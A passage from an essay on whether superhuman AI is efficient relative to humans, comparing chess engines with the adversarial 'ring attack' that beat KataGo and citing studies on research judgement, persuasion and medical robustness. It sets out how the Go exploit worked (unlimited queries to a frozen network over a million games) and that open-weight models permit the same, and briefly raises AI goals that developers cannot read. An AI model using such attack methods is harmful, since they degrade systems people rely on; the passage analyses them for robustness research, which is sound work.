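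In Go, a person may also remain useful after the cyborg period ends, because someone who adds almost nothing to KataGo in normal games could still stop it from losing to a ring attack. The essay's three periods describe which combination of human and AI performs best in ordinary work, so they do not show when an AI becomes safe from adversaries.

### Conditions behind the chess result

Conditions were unusually favourable for chess engines to reach the point where people could add little to their play. The rules of chess are fixed, so an engine can calculate exactly what each move leads to. A general AI has something similar when it writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In business or war, it has to learn how the world works, and other people can change the rules. Yudkowsky's requirement that the AI have at least as good a model of the world as any human is hard to meet in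 those settings, whereas a chess engine starts with a perfect model of the game.

Chess players also agree on the goal. Specialists can come close to such agreement if the question is narrow enough. In the study by Wu and colleagues, three physicians rated each possible action on a nine-point scale, and for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions their ratings differed by no more than two points. However, they considered only harm to the patient and ignored cost.

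People find it harder to agree about research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced researchers compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The estimated agreement between people was 77%, even after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and judgements they did not feel strongly about had been removed. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But an AI with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, so this test cannot show that an AI is efficient.

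Efficiency is relative to an agent's own goal, so we need to know the goal to test whether the agent is efficient. A general AI's goals may be unclear even to its developers, who then can't easily tell whether a strange plan is a mistake or a good way to achieve something they did not want.

The remaining advantages of chess for AI are unlimited practice and quick feedback. Programming and some computer experiments offer both, but no AI can fight a million wars to learn from them. Still, AI can outperform people when feedback is slow. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best individual forecaster in the venture tournament, where results came only later.

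Superhuman performance can also be mistaken for efficiency when an AI is compared with experts. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline. The experts had the same computing budget as the AI and the same AI agent to write the code, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. An AI that beat this baseline would have chosen experiments better than the experts did, but the experts might still be able to improve its choices.

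### Conditions behind the Go exploit

KataGo's network was frozen between games, which also helped the attack. Most general models today are similar, in that they can use information from a conversation but their networks usually stay the same until the developer releases a new version.

The adversary could also query KataGo's network without limit, and it played more than a million games. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. A developer that offers a model only online can limit the number of queries and look for suspicious ones. Outsiders can't practice at all against a model that a developer keeps to itself.

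Practice against a capable AI does not always reveal a weakness. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed with people, including world championship debaters and professional canvassers, at changing others' minds. In a follow-up study, the experts practised against the AI that had beaten them, reviewed their earlier results and saw what the AI would have said at key moments. They still lost, and matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

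This is evidence that an AI can remain superhuman in an open-ended domain even against a prepared human opponent. But the experts were trying to persuade a third person, not to make the AI fail, and they had nothing like a million practice games. They also had no program trained to find the AI's weaknesses. People learned to beat KataGo with the help of such a program.

Finally, the opponent in Go makes every second move, and KataGo has to keep playing. Outside games, an adversary usually controls only part of what an AI sees, and the AI may be able to check the facts elsewhere or decline the task. Still, small changes to a question can matter. For each of 100 medical cases, Wu and colleagues had physicians approve ten changes that should not have affected the right advice, such as an extra detail from the patient's history. Every model they tested gave worse advice on the changed cases.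 Nobody chose these changes to fool a particular model, so a determined adversary could probably do more damage.

A more capable AI might ignore such details, but the people testing it would also have more capable tools. Amateurs beat KataGo with a plan that another program had discovered. The claim that a superintelligence would be efficient relative to humanity is much stronger if "humanity" includes people with AI systems trained to find its errors than if it means people working alone.
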